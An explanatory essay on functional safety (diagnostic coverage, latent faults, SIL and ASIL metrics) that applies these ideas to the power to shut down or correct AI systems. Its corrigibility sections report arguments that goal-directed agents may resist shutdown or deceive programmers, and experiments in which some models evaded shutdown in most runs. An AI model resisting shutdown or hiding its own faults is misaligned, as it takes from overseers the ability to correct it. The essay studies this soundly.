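# Diagnostic coverage and latent faults in functional safety, and what they imply for the power to shut down or correct an AI system

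## Safety functions, faults and the power to stop

Functional safety is the part of a system's overall safety that depends on a protective system acting correctly when needed. It covers devices that must detect a danger and respond to it, but not passive protection such as a wall around a fuel tank. Engineers in the field assume that these devices break. Much of their work is estimating how often they fail, whether they fail safely or dangerously, and whether anyone would find out before the device was needed. They credit a protective mechanism only for the share of dangerous failures it catches, which they call its diagnostic coverage. They separately count latent faults, which go unnoticed and cause harm only when something else also fails.

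AI safety has its own protective measure, which is the overseers' power to stop or correct an AI system by shutting it down, rolling it back to an earlier version or retraining it. Much of the theoretical writing about that power concerns whether a capable system would resist. A functional safety engineer would probably first ask whether the overseers would know that there was anything to correct.

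### A tank and its trip

For example, a tank might receive petrol from a pipeline while an operator in the control room watches a level gauge and stops the delivery before the tank overfills. Because the gauge can stick and the operator can look away, the plant adds an overfill trip, which is an automatic protective stop. The trip has its own sensor near the top of the tank, such as a hinged float. The sensor sends a signal to the decision logic, which may be a relay or a small dedicated computer. When the signal crosses a set limit, the logic commands a valve on the inlet pipe to close. The sensor, logic and valve together carry out one safety function, which is to shut the inlet when the petrol reaches the limit level.

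The safe state is the condition that the function brings about, here an isolated tank with the petrol still inside it. The safe state is often "off", but switching off an aircraft's engines in flight does not make it safe. Even isolating the tank can be dangerous, since a valve that closes suddenly against a moving column of liquid can burst the pipe upstream. Somebody has to work out beforehand which state is safe and how to get there.

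A fault is an abnormal condition in a component, such as rust on the float's hinge. A failure is the loss of the component's ability to do its job, as when the hinge seizes and the float no longer rises. The rust may be there for years before that happens. The same event can be a failure at one level of the system and a fault at another, so the float's failure is a fault in the trip as a whole. If the trip fails by closing the valve on an ordinary afternoon, the delivery stops and everyone on site notices. If it fails with the float stuck down, the tank fills and empties as before, and the trip looks like a working one until the level reaches the limit.

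Engineers separate random hardware failures from systematic ones. Corrosion, wear and breakage cause random failures. Nobody can predict when a given hinge will seize, but a large population of hinges seizes at a fairly steady rate. Systematic failures come from mistakes in the specification, the design or the working process. If a designer orders floats 0.8 times as dense as water for a petrol tank, they will all pass a test in a bucket of water but sink in the tank, because petrol is less dense than they are. Replacing a bad float with an identical one doesn't help, and engineers can learn very little about such a mistake from a failure rate.

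Engineers describe random failures by their rate, λ (lambda), the expected number of failures per hour. They often quote it in FIT ("failures in time"), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours. With a constant rate, the chance that a component has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. Suppose a tank's float sensor has a dangerous failure rate of 1,000 FIT, or 10⁻⁶ per hour (the tank's figures are illustrative). The chance of a dangerous failure within a year (8,760 hours) is then about 0.9%, and a company with a thousand such tanks should expect about nine dangerous failures a year. This rate gives a mean time to failure of 114 years, but no float lasts that long, because the rate applies only during the component's useful life, before it wears out.

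The trip needs all three parts, so their failure rates add. If the logic has a rate of 100 FIT and the valve 2,000, the whole function has a dangerous failure rate of 3,100 FIT, or about a 2.7% chance of failing within a year if nobody inspects it. Plants therefore add safety mechanisms, which are technical means of detecting faults or controlling failures so that the equipment reaches or keeps a safe state. The trip is itself a safety mechanism for the tank, and it can contain smaller ones, such as a circuit that raises an alarm when the wire from the sensor breaks.

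### Protection on demand and continuous protection

The overfill trip rarely has to act. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), puts a function in low-demand mode when it has to act no more than once a year. The natural measure for such a function is its average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when needed. If the gauge and the operator between them let the level reach the limit once in ten years, and the trip has a PFD of 0.005, the tank should overflow about once in 2,000 years.

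Other safety functions work continuously. A controller that keeps a car's electric steering from turning the wheel on its own must work throughout the drive, and if it fails dangerously, an accident may follow within seconds. There is no waiting period like the one that made the failed float dangerous, so engineers measure dangerous failures per hour. They use the same measure for functions that act on demand more than once a year.

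IEC 61508 grades both kinds of function by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4:

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | Frequent demand or continuous: dangerous failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,000 to 10,000 FIT |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 FIT |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10 to 100 FIT |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 to 10 FIT |

The right-hand figures, in failures per hour, are the left-hand ones divided by ten thousand, roughly the number of hours in a year. Engineers estimate how often the tank would overflow without the trip, decide how often an overflow would be tolerable, and read off the level the trip has to reach. Meeting the target failure rate is not enough, because the standard also sets requirements for redundancy and for the quality of the design process. The float that sinks in petrol could have an excellent failure rate and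 still not work.

Car makers use a different scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least stringent, to D. Engineers assign it by asking how badly a malfunction could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how well the driver or other people could control the outcome. The electronics can therefore meet a lower level if the driver could easily avoid harm by braking. A malfunction gets ASIL D only if the answers to all three questions are the worst possible. An ASIL has no fixed equivalent among the SILs.

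### Two standards and their editions

IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 in parts between 1998 and 2000, as a basic standard for any industry that protects people with electrical or programmable equipment. Individual industries then adapted it. An overfill trip at a fuel depot, for example, would fall under IEC 61511, the process industry's version. For cars, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued ISO 26262 in 2011 and revised it in 2018. The first edition covered passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) extended the scope to all road vehicles except mopeds. It added requirements for trucks, buses and motorcycles, added guidance for semiconductors, and revised the targets for the metrics used to judge hardware. Both editions cover hazards caused by malfunctioning electronic systems, whether the malfunction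 comes from a random hardware failure or a systematic one.

The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, is still in force. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, Ladkin (2022) told fellow safety specialists that a draft of the third edition had gone to the national committees for comment, and that some of its contents would make people very unhappy. IEC put a later draft of the software part to a vote between February and May 2025. The final vote on the general requirements, which now include a clarification about artificial intelligence, closed on 13 November 2026. In the middle of that month, the new edition was still in development and had no publication date. The 61508 Association, a cross-industry group that nominates members to the British standards committee, expects it in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

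### Corrigibility

In AI safety, the usual word for a system's openness to being stopped or changed is corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. For almost any goal, the agent achieves more if it keeps running with that goal intact, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown and to mislead programmers who might want to alter it. The paper calls an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", and sets four requirements. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least report the breakage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including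 in any new systems it builds. The paper tries to write a scoring rule that would make an agent behave this way towards a shutdown button, but leaves the problem open. If the reward for obeying the button is too small, the agent gains by keeping people from pressing it, and if the reward is too large, the agent gains by getting them to press it, possibly by doing something harmful on purpose.

That definition combines two properties, and a system can have the first without the second. Non-resistance, or weak corrigibility, means that the system does not oppose being stopped or corrected. Active support, or strong corrigibility, means that it also helps its overseers find and fix problems, including problems in itself. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes the weak property when it says that a corrigible system will not work against its operators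 to prevent a shutdown, provided that safe shutdown procedures are already in place. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, likewise wants them to avoid "undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI". The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked for much more in a 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*. He wanted systems that help him work out whether he built the right AI, correct his mistakes and stay informed about what the AI is doing, and he contrasted this with narrow behaviour such as respecting an off-switch. He also expected such systems to become more corrigible over time, because an agent that wants what its overseer wants would build successors that want the same. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that, outside a few simple cases, strong corrigibility requires the system to work out human values, which is a large part of what corrigibility was supposed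 to let people postpone.

### The last link

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to secure even non-resistance to shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that those who think it is hard need far more assumptions and evidence than they have supplied. He reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) evaded shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to comply cut this to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad adds that other researchers eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to shut down, or why. None of these experiments involved a task where continuing to run would do serious harm,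 so they don't support a confident conclusion either way.

Even if Thorstad's doubts are right and the systems do shut down "when requested to do so", as he formulates the problem, somebody still has to make the request. Soares and colleagues also pass over this step. They say programmers can easily correct today's systems by halting and rewriting them "when a bug is discovered". In their mathematical model, the programmers either press the button or do not, with a probability that the agent's earlier action can shift. The model does not represent whether the programmers had grounds to press it. That is a reasonable simplification for studying the agent's incentives, but it leaves the discovery of the bug outside the theory.

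Comparing an AI system with the tank shows where the omission lies. The comparison is a small inference from the engineering, not a claim in these papers. Noticing that an AI system has gone wrong corresponds to the sensor, the decision to intervene to the logic, and the power to stop or correct the system to the valve. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a paper about AI systems that learn people's goals from their behaviour, similarly describes a shutdown button as something for the event that "all other assurances failed". Making an AI system not resist shutdown or correction is like improving the valve. A flawless valve would cut the tank's dangerous failure rate from 3,100 FIT to 1,100, but no further work on the valve could lower it again. If the float stuck down, the tank would still overflow because the valve would stay open.

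With active support, a system that reports its own faults would do part of the sensor's work. But the sensor would then be inside the equipment it is supposed to monitor, and an engineer would want to know whether the fault that makes the system dangerous could also prevent the report. With either property, the overseers' power to stop the system is the last link in a protective chain, and it is unclear how much protection that power provides when the first link, noticing the fault, may fail without anyone knowing.

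## Diagnostic coverage and the faults a mechanism misses

Diagnostic coverage is the fraction of a part's dangerous failure rate that its diagnostics detect. If a part fails dangerously at 1,000 FIT and its diagnostics detect 400 FIT of those failures, its coverage is 40%. The other 600 FIT stay hidden until somebody tests the part or the plant needs it. Calculating coverage is easier than deciding what counts as detecting a failure or confirming that the figure really is 40%.

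### Two definitions

IEC 61508 counts only dangerous failures. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the rate of dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures:

DC = λDD / (λDD + λDU)

DD stands for "dangerous detected" and DU for "dangerous undetected". *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2006) explains that the equipment's online diagnostics reveal DD failures, while only a periodic proof test reveals DU failures. A DU failure may therefore be easy to find when someone tests for it.

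Suppose that broken wiring accounts for 400 of the tank float sensor's 1,000 FIT of dangerous failures, and a seized hinge for the other 600. The circuit that raises an alarm when the wire breaks detects all the wiring failures, but it can't detect a seized hinge, because a float stuck down sends a normal signal. The sensor's coverage is therefore 40%. If the logic and the valve have no diagnostics, the coverage of the whole trip is 400 out of 3,100 FIT, or 13%. Even perfect sensor diagnostics would raise that only to 32%, since nearly two-thirds of the dangerous failures happen in the valve.

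ISO 26262 has a wider definition. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, a glossary of the standard's terms, defines diagnostic coverage as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that the safety mechanisms have "detected or controlled". The words "or controlled" extend the definition to mechanisms that stop a fault from doing harm without anyone noticing it.

The classic example is a circuit built in three copies, with a voter that passes on the majority's value. When one copy fails, the other two outvote it and the output stays correct, so nobody learns of the failure unless the designer has added something that reports the disagreement. If a second copy then fails in the same way, the two bad copies outvote the good one. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, call keeping the output correct in this way fault masking. They warn that it can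 hide a gradual loss of protective redundancy, and say that practical designs therefore usually add error detection.

A mechanism that controls faults without detecting them doesn't always let them accumulate. *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (Hoque, Ait Mohamed and Savaria, 2017) describes a technique called "blind scrubbing" for spacecraft chips whose circuits depend on the contents of a memory. Radiation flips bits in that memory, which changes the circuit. Blind scrubbing periodically reloads the memory from a clean copy without first checking for errors. Unlike the voter, it repairs the faults, however many there are, though nobody finds out how many there were. Its weakness is the wait between reloads, which can last hours or days on missions short of power.

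The usual summary, that engineers give a mechanism credit only for the faults it detects, therefore fits IEC 61508 but is too narrow for ISO 26262. Under ISO 26262's wording, the voter earns credit for the first failed copy even if nobody knows that copy has failed. ISO 26262 accounts for this unnoticed loss of protection separately, in its count of latent faults.

IEC's definition also has a gap, because detecting a failure does not repair it. An alarm that nobody answers counts in the formula as much as one that brings a technician within the hour. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that engineers who treat detected dangerous failures as harmless are assuming that somebody repairs them at once and that the plant compensates in the meantime. For example, a trip that normally acts when two of its three sensors agree might, after one fails, act on either of the remaining two. *Quantified Fault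 Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (*In Compliance Magazine*, 2016) uses stricter wording than either standard, "detected and mitigated". Taken literally, that would exclude both the unanswered alarm and the silent voter.

### Self-repairing computers

The idea of coverage comes from computing. By the 1960s, engineers were designing computers that could replace their own failed parts with spares. A spare helps only if the computer detects the failure, locates the failed part, isolates it and recovers. *Imperfect Fault Coverage*, a textbook chapter, lists these steps and notes that if one of them fails, a single broken component can bring down the system even when working spares are available.

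Avižienis and colleagues credit Bouricius, Carter and Schneider's *Reliability modeling techniques for self-repairing computer systems* (1969) with bringing coverage into reliability calculations. Lecture slides for a university course, *Computer System Analysis*, define coverage as the probability that, given a fault, the system can tolerate it and keep delivering proper service. This is broader than detection because it also includes recovery. The safety standards instead define coverage as a share of a failure rate, but the two measures agree if engineers weight each fault by how often it occurs. The thesis *Computer systems* shows how to do that weighting and how to allow for faults in the recovery hardware.

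Coverage matters because it limits what redundancy can achieve. Suppose a computer fails once in 10,000 hours on average and takes ten hours to repair, and a second, identical computer runs alongside it. One or the other fails about every 5,000 hours. If the working computer always takes over, the pair goes down only when that computer also fails during the ten-hour repair. The chance of that is about 1 in 1,000, so the pair lasts about 5 million hours on average, or 570 years.

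If the takeover fails one time in a hundred, the pair goes down after 1.1% of failures instead of 0.1%, and its average life drops to about 455,000 hours, or 52 years. Repairing the machines ten times faster would only cut the 1.1% to 1.01%. Arnold (1973), working at Bell Telephone Laboratories, showed in *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model* that even a small number of single faults that defeat the duplication can severely reduce the average time to failure of duplicated, repairable systems like this one.

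Similarly, Hoque and colleagues found in a probabilistic model of a small signal-processing circuit that a design with redundant parts but low fault detection coverage was sometimes no more reliable than one with high coverage and no redundancy. High coverage didn't always bring high reliability, because the delay before the next scrub also mattered.

### The steering motor

A worked example from In Compliance Magazine shows how car engineers use the figure. In electric power steering, a motor helps the driver turn the wheel, and a chip called an H-bridge driver operates the switches that feed the motor. If the chip fails in a way that lets too much current through, the motor can turn the wheel on its own. The article estimates the rate of this failure at 28 FIT. The failure can cause the hazard by itself, so it is a potential single-point fault.

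The safety mechanism is a rationality check. Sensors measure the current going into the motor, and software on the microcontroller checks whether it is plausible. If the current is implausibly high, the mechanism opens a relay to cut the motor's power. The car then loses its steering assistance, which is also a hazard, but usually a lesser one than a wheel that turns by itself.

The article takes a coverage of 90% for this check from an annex of ISO 26262. The 28 FIT then divide into two parts:

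- 28 × (1 − 0.90) = 2.8 FIT, which the check misses.
- 28 × 0.90 = 25.2 FIT, which the check catches as long as it is working.

The 2.8 FIT are residual faults. ISO 26262 calls a fault single-point only if no safety mechanism guards the element against it. If there is a mechanism, the faults it doesn't cover are residual. Both kinds lead directly to the hazard, and the two terms differ only in whether the element has any protection. The 25.2 FIT do harm only if the check has also failed, so engineers have to examine them together with failures of the check's own parts.

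The 90% describes how capable the check is when all its parts work, but gives little information about which faults it misses. A check for implausibly high current could miss, every time, a fault that sends a wrong but believable current through the motor. Or it could miss one in ten faults of every kind, perhaps because of sensor noise. Both cases give 2.8 FIT. Running the same check more often might help with the noise, but detecting the believable wrong current requires a different check.

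For ASIL D, ISO 26262 proposes a limit of 10 FIT on the random hardware failures that lead to any one such hazard. The driver chip alone would reach nearly three times that limit without the check, but with it the residual faults come to 28% of the limit. If the check had a coverage of only 60%, they would come to 11.2 FIT, and the design would still exceed the limit.

### The single-point fault metric

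ISO 26262 also sets a target for how well the whole design covers faults that could cause the hazard directly. This is the single-point fault metric (SPFM):

SPFM = 1 − Σ(λSPF + λRF) / Σλ

λSPF is the rate of single-point faults, λRF is the rate of residual faults, and λ is the total failure rate of a part. The sums run over all the safety-related hardware. As Semiconductor Engineering lists them, the targets are at least 90% for ASIL B, 97% for ASIL C and 99% for ASIL D.

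For the motor driver alone, the metric is 1 − 2.8/28, or 90%, which just reaches ASIL B. But the metric applies to the whole design, so well-covered parts can make up for a poorly covered one. If the steering system had 300 FIT of safety-related hardware and every other part had perfect coverage, the same driver with the same check would give 1 − 2.8/300, or 99.1%, enough for ASIL D. The averaging is reasonable up to a point, because the driver contributes the same 2.8 FIT either way, but a high value for the system doesn't guarantee a high value for every part.

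The denominator also includes safe faults, which cannot cause the hazard. An engineer can therefore raise the metric by covering more of the dangerous faults or by showing that more of the faults are safe.

### Where the percentage comes from

Engineers usually organise this work in a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). William Goble and colleagues developed it from the late 1980s, by adding failure rates and diagnostics to an older method that only listed how parts fail and what happens next. In its simplest form, an FMEDA is a long spreadsheet. Each row holds one way in which one component can fail, with its failure rate, the share of those failures that are safe, and the coverage of whatever mechanism guards against it. The residual rate for the row is:

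λRF = λ × (1 − safe share) × (1 − DC)

If a failure mode has a rate of 20 FIT, half of its failures are safe, and a mechanism covers 90% of the rest, then the rate of unsafe failures the mechanism misses is 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 FIT. Adding up the rows gives the totals for the device.

Each of the three inputs can be unreliable. Data on how often electronic components fail vary widely, according to In Compliance Magazine. The safe share is often a convention. An engineer's blog post at the chip maker Analog Devices discusses the common assumption that half of a chip's failures are safe and half dangerous. The example in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 applies this assumption to the whole chip, while the one in IEC 61508 applies it only to some of the failure modes. According to the post, some experts now disapprove of the assumption, partly because it leaves no room for failures that have no effect.

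The quickest source for a coverage figure is the standards. Both standards contain tables that rate diagnostic techniques as low (60%), medium (90%) or high (99%) coverage, and an engineer who uses a recognised technique can claim the listed level with a justification. The steps are coarse, since moving from 90% to 99% cuts the residual rate by a factor of ten. For the steering driver, it would turn 2.8 FIT into 0.28. The tables also describe techniques in general, so somebody still has to judge whether a particular sensor, with its software and thresholds, deserves the figure.

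Engineers can instead measure coverage by fault injection, deliberately putting faults into a design and checking whether the safety mechanisms react. For chips, they usually do this in simulation, before the chip exists. They run the fault-free design and record its outputs and the signals from its safety mechanisms. Then they insert one fault, run the same program again and compare the results. If a safety mechanism's signal has changed, they class the fault as detected. They repeat this for every fault on the list.

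Fault injection measures how often a mechanism actually reacts to faults, at least in simulation, but the result depends on which faults are injected and which program is running. A fault in a circuit that the program never uses has no visible effect, so nobody can tell from the run whether it is harmless.

### One processor, two grades

*An automated formal-based approach for reducing undetected faults* (Augusto da Silva, Bagbaba and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the result can change without any change to the hardware. The team, from the design-software company Cadence and Delft University of Technology, studied an open-source processor design for cars. Error-correcting codes protected its memories, and a library of self-test programs checked the rest of its logic. They wanted to reach a higher ASIL without adding redundant hardware.

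For the logic, the team simulated every gate connection stuck at 0 and then stuck at 1, a total of 96,354 faults. The self-test programs detected 50,412 of them. The team calculated coverage as detected faults divided by all faults that are not safe. To find the safe faults, they used formal analysis, in which software proves mathematically that no input can make a fault disturb the output. This removed 8,020 faults from the denominator.

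In the paper's new step, the team ran a hundred benchmark programs and recorded which parts of the processor the programs never used. A tool translated this record into rules for the formal analysis, for example that a certain signal always stays at zero. Under those rules, the analysis found another 2,079 faults that could not disturb any safety-critical function.

| Stage | Faults detected | Faults classed as safe | Coverage of the logic |
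|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection alone | 50,412 | 0 | 52.32% |
| After formal analysis | 50,412 | 8,020 | 57.07% |
| After adding the usage rules | 50,412 | 10,099 | 58.45% |

The number of detected faults is the same in every row. The gain from the last step is 1.15% in the abstract but 1.38% in the results section, and the fault counts support the larger figure. Reclassifying about 2% of the logic faults raised the single-point fault metric for the whole processor to 97.3%, just over the 97% that ASIL C requires, and so moved the design up from ASIL B.

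A fault that cannot affect safety should not be counted as dangerous, so the earlier figure may have been too low. The team's "undetected" class also includes faults with unknown effects, some of which are surely harmless. But the gain depends on the assumption that a hundred benchmark programs represent what the processor will do in a car. The researchers reviewed the 3,884 assumptions and 63 further rules by hand, and they warn that too strict a set would wrongly class dangerous faults as safe.

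The memories made up 91.3% of the fault space, but the team did not inject faults into them and took their 99% coverage from the recommendations in ISO 26262's tables. The final 97.3% combines that figure with a measurement, a set of mathematical proofs and some assumptions about use, so it is not a physical property of the chip. In Compliance Magazine similarly describes fault tree analysis, which traces a hazard back to its possible causes, as "a structured record of the analyst's best understanding".

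### Safe failure fraction

IEC 61508 uses a second ratio to decide how much redundancy a safety function needs. Lundteigen and Rausand suggest that the standard's approach reflects low confidence in reliability calculations. These usually leave out software and systematic failures, and their failure data are uncertain. The standard therefore caps the SIL that a device can claim, however good its calculated failure rate is. The cap depends on the device's complexity, on whether there is a spare, and on the safe failure fraction (SFF):

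SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

λS is the rate of safe failures, such as a trip that closes the valve for no reason. The numerator adds the dangerous failures that diagnostics detect, on the assumption that somebody will deal with them. The SILs that the standard allows are:

| Safe failure fraction | Simple device, no spare | Simple device, one spare | Complex device, no spare | Complex device, one spare |
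|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | Not allowed | SIL 1 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| Over 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

A device counts as simple if its failures are well understood and it has a good field record, as many valves do. Devices that run application software usually count as complex. "One spare" means the function survives one fault.

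A high safe failure fraction saves money because a function can need fewer sensors. exida's *The Architectural Constraint Blind Side*, a blog post from a company that certifies such equipment, gives the example of a SIL 2 function that trips when two sensors agree. It needs four generic sensors, or possibly three if they are certified and have diagnostics. If the certified sensors have a safe failure fraction between 90% and 99%, two can be enough.

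Manufacturers therefore have a reason to want a high fraction, and they can raise it by making a device trip more often for no reason. Suppose a complex device has 100 FIT of dangerous undetected failures, 100 FIT of safe failures and no diagnostics. Its safe failure fraction is 100/200, or 50%, and the standard doesn't allow it to work without a spare. If the device is changed so that it trips for no reason ten times as often, its safe failures rise to 1,000 FIT and the fraction to 1,000/1,100, or 91%. The standard then allows a SIL 2 claim without a spare, although the device is exactly as likely as before to fail when somebody needs it. An engineer who removed those extra 900 FIT of nuisance trips would lose the SIL 2 claim.

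Lundteigen and Rausand wrote in 2006 that raising the safe failure fraction by adding safe failures is probably not what the standards intend and may not be good engineering, and that recovering from a safe failure can itself be hazardous. In their 2009 journal article *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508*, which uses examples from offshore oil and gas, they returned to the question of whether the constraints have their intended effect.

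Lundteigen and Rausand's teaching slides, *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, point to the source of the trouble. The fraction can be interpreted as the probability that a failure is safe, given that a failure has occurred, so it contains no information about how often failures occur. Diagnostic coverage doesn't measure this either, but an engineer can't raise it by adding safe failures, because they don't appear in its formula. In the example, the device's coverage is zero before and after the change.

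The same objection applies to the single-point fault metric in ISO 26262, and this follows from its formula. If the 100 FIT were residual faults in a car and the rest were safe faults, the metric would also rise from 50% to 91% and pass the ASIL B target.

The safe failure fraction is a useful second check when failure data are uncertain, which is roughly why the standard includes it. Because it is a ratio, it stays the same if someone underestimates all the failure rates by a factor of ten, whereas the calculated failure rate will be ten times too low.

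Besides the safe failure fraction requirement, the device must always meet the target failure rate for its SIL, and adding safe failures doesn't help with that. In the example, however, the failure rate target offers little protection. If somebody tests the device thoroughly once a year, 100 FIT of undetected failures gives it an average probability of failure on demand of about 0.0004, which is good enough for SIL 3. The safe failure fraction decides whether the device needs a spare, and extra nuisance trips can raise that fraction enough to meet the requirement.

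The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 answered part of the criticism. Under the first edition, a failure was safe if it didn't stop the device from doing its safety job, so even a failure with no effect counted in the device's favour. According to The Safety Critical Systems Handbook's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, the revision emphasised that "safe" covers only failures that force a safe state, such as a spurious trip. If 900 of the 1,000 FIT in the example were failures with no effect, the fraction would fall back to 50%. If all 1,000 were spurious trips, it would stay at 91%. The revision therefore stops manufacturers from raising the figure with irrelevant failures, but spurious trips can still raise it.

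The 2010 edition also added Route 2H, which lets an engineer ignore the safe failure fraction if the design has a set minimum of redundancy and users have supplied adequate data on how often the device fails in practice. The route uses evidence from the field in place of a ratio that manufacturers can inflate. It suits a valve that thousands of plants have used for years much better than a new device with new software, for which nobody yet has the data.

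Engineers can still use the older method, now called Route 1H. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university text revised in July 2026, covers both routes. The draft third edition of the standard's hardware part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps both the annex on calculating diagnostic coverage and safe failure fraction and the tables that cap the SIL of simple and complex devices.

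## Latent faults in the safeguard itself

The steering check covers 90% of the motor driver's dangerous failures, but only while every part of the check works. One part is the relay that cuts the motor's power. If its contacts have welded together, the software can still detect an implausibly high current, but it can't open the relay. Nobody in the car can tell, because the relay stays closed anyway while the motor driver is healthy.

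### What makes a fault latent

ISO 26262 calls the welded relay a multiple-point fault because it leads to the hazard only in combination with another, independent fault. When one other fault is enough, as here, engineers also call it a dual-point fault. A latent fault is a multiple-point fault that no safety mechanism detects and the driver does not perceive within the multiple-point fault detection interval. Semiconductor Engineering defines this interval as the time available to detect the fault before it can contribute to a failure.

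A fault that the driver perceives in time is therefore not latent, even if no circuit in the car detects it. If the relay's contacts stuck open instead of closed, the motor would lose power, and the driver would feel the wheel grow heavy. A dead warning lamp is less obvious. Many cars light every warning lamp for a few seconds at start-up, which lets a driver notice that one stays dark. A driver who never looks won't perceive the fault, so engineers have to decide in advance how much attention to expect.

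Whether a fault counts as latent also depends on the time allowed for detecting it. Suppose the relay welds shut halfway through a drive and a test finds the fault the next time the car starts. If the time limit is longer than a drive, the fault doesn't count as latent, even though the car finished its journey without a working check.

Latent faults are easy to confuse with residual faults and residual risk. The steering system's residual faults, which the plausibility check misses and which occur at a rate of 2.8 FIT, can each turn the wheel immediately. The welded relay causes no unwanted steering until the motor driver also fails. A better plausibility check would reduce the residual faults without helping with the relay, and testing the relay would not change the 2.8 FIT.

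Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safety measures, not a type of fault. ISO 26262 requires engineers to keep it reasonable, but not to remove it. Residual and latent faults both contribute to it, as do mistakes in the check's software and the loss of steering assistance when the check works correctly and opens the relay.

### From a stuck relay to a turning wheel

A relay failure is dangerous only if it happens before the motor driver fails. The failed relay harms nobody by itself, but if the motor driver then fails, the relay does not cut the power and the motor turns the wheel. If the motor driver fails first, the relay opens as intended, and the owner presumably has the car repaired before anything else breaks.

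The design in In Compliance Magazine tests the relay at start-up, checking that it switches on and off when commanded, to find a broken relay before it is needed. The article assumes that a car starts about once per hour of operation. The relay can still be broken at the critical moment. It may have a fault that the test doesn't reveal, such as contacts that open at rest but can't interrupt a heavy current, and it may have had that fault for years. Or it may have failed during the drive, after passing the test.

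For small failure rates, the article's formula for the chance that the relay is broken comes to:

P = λT(1 − Y) + λtY

λ is the rate at which the relay gets stuck, T is the car's operating life, t is the time between tests, and Y is the share of relay faults that the test catches. The article takes 9,500 hours as a typical operating life. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 25 FIT and Y is 90%. The two parts are then:

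- 25 × 10⁻⁹ × 9,500 × 0.10 = 0.000024, for faults that the test misses.
- 25 × 10⁻⁹ × 1 × 0.90 = 0.00000002, for faults since the last test.

The faults that the test misses contribute about a thousand times more to the chance of a broken relay than the faults it catches. Testing the relay every half hour would therefore reduce that chance by almost nothing, while a test that caught 99% of relay faults would cut it nearly tenfold.

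The 25.2 FIT of motor driver failures that the check covers add 25.2 × 0.000024, or 0.0006 FIT, to the rate of the hazard. This estimate is conservative, at roughly double the true figure. The formula uses the chance that the relay fails at any time in the car's life, but a relay failure does harm only if it happens before the motor driver fails.

Adding the 2.8 FIT of residual faults gives 2.8006 FIT for the motor driver. An In Compliance Magazine calculation, using representative values from a real automotive system, gave a similar split, with 99.98% of the danger from residual faults and 0.02% from dual-point ones. Engineers repeat the calculation for every part that could cause the hazard and add up the results. The sum is the probabilistic metric for hardware failures (PMHF), an average rate over the life of the car, which should stay below 10 FIT for ASIL D.

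Because the dual-point part is so small, engineers often leave it out early in a design. According to the article, this is acceptable as a working estimate but isn't cautious. A more cautious shortcut is to add up the chances of all the latent faults and multiply the sum by the total rate of safety-related failures. This treats any broken mechanism as if it left every part of the car unprotected.

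The calculation also assumes that the relay and the motor driver fail independently. The article cites evidence that analysts tend to assume correlated events are independent. If a single voltage surge could weld the relay and damage the motor driver, 0.0006 FIT would be far too low.

### The latent fault metric

A car maker could omit the start-up test and barely change the PMHF. The chance of a broken relay would rise from 0.000024 to 0.00024, and the total for the motor driver from 2.8006 to 2.806 FIT. ISO 26262 has a separate measure, the latent fault metric (LFM), that responds much more strongly:

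LFM = 1 − Σλ(MPF,L) / Σ(λ − λSPF − λRF)

λ(MPF,L) is the rate of latent multiple-point faults, and the other symbols are the same as in the single-point fault metric. The denominator leaves out single-point and residual faults because they cause the hazard on their own and the single-point metric already counts them.

Some web pages divide by the total failure rate instead, which makes a design look better than it is. If a design has a total failure rate of 1,000 FIT, of which 100 are single-point or residual and 380 are latent, the correct formula gives 1 − 380/900, or 57.8%, which is too low for ASIL B, while dividing by the total gives 62%, which is high enough.

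Semiconductor Engineering lists the targets for both ratios, and In Compliance Magazine those for the overall failure rate:

| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Overall failure rate (PMHF) | below 100 FIT, recommended | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

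The latent fault targets are looser, which makes sense because a latent fault needs a second failure before anyone is hurt.

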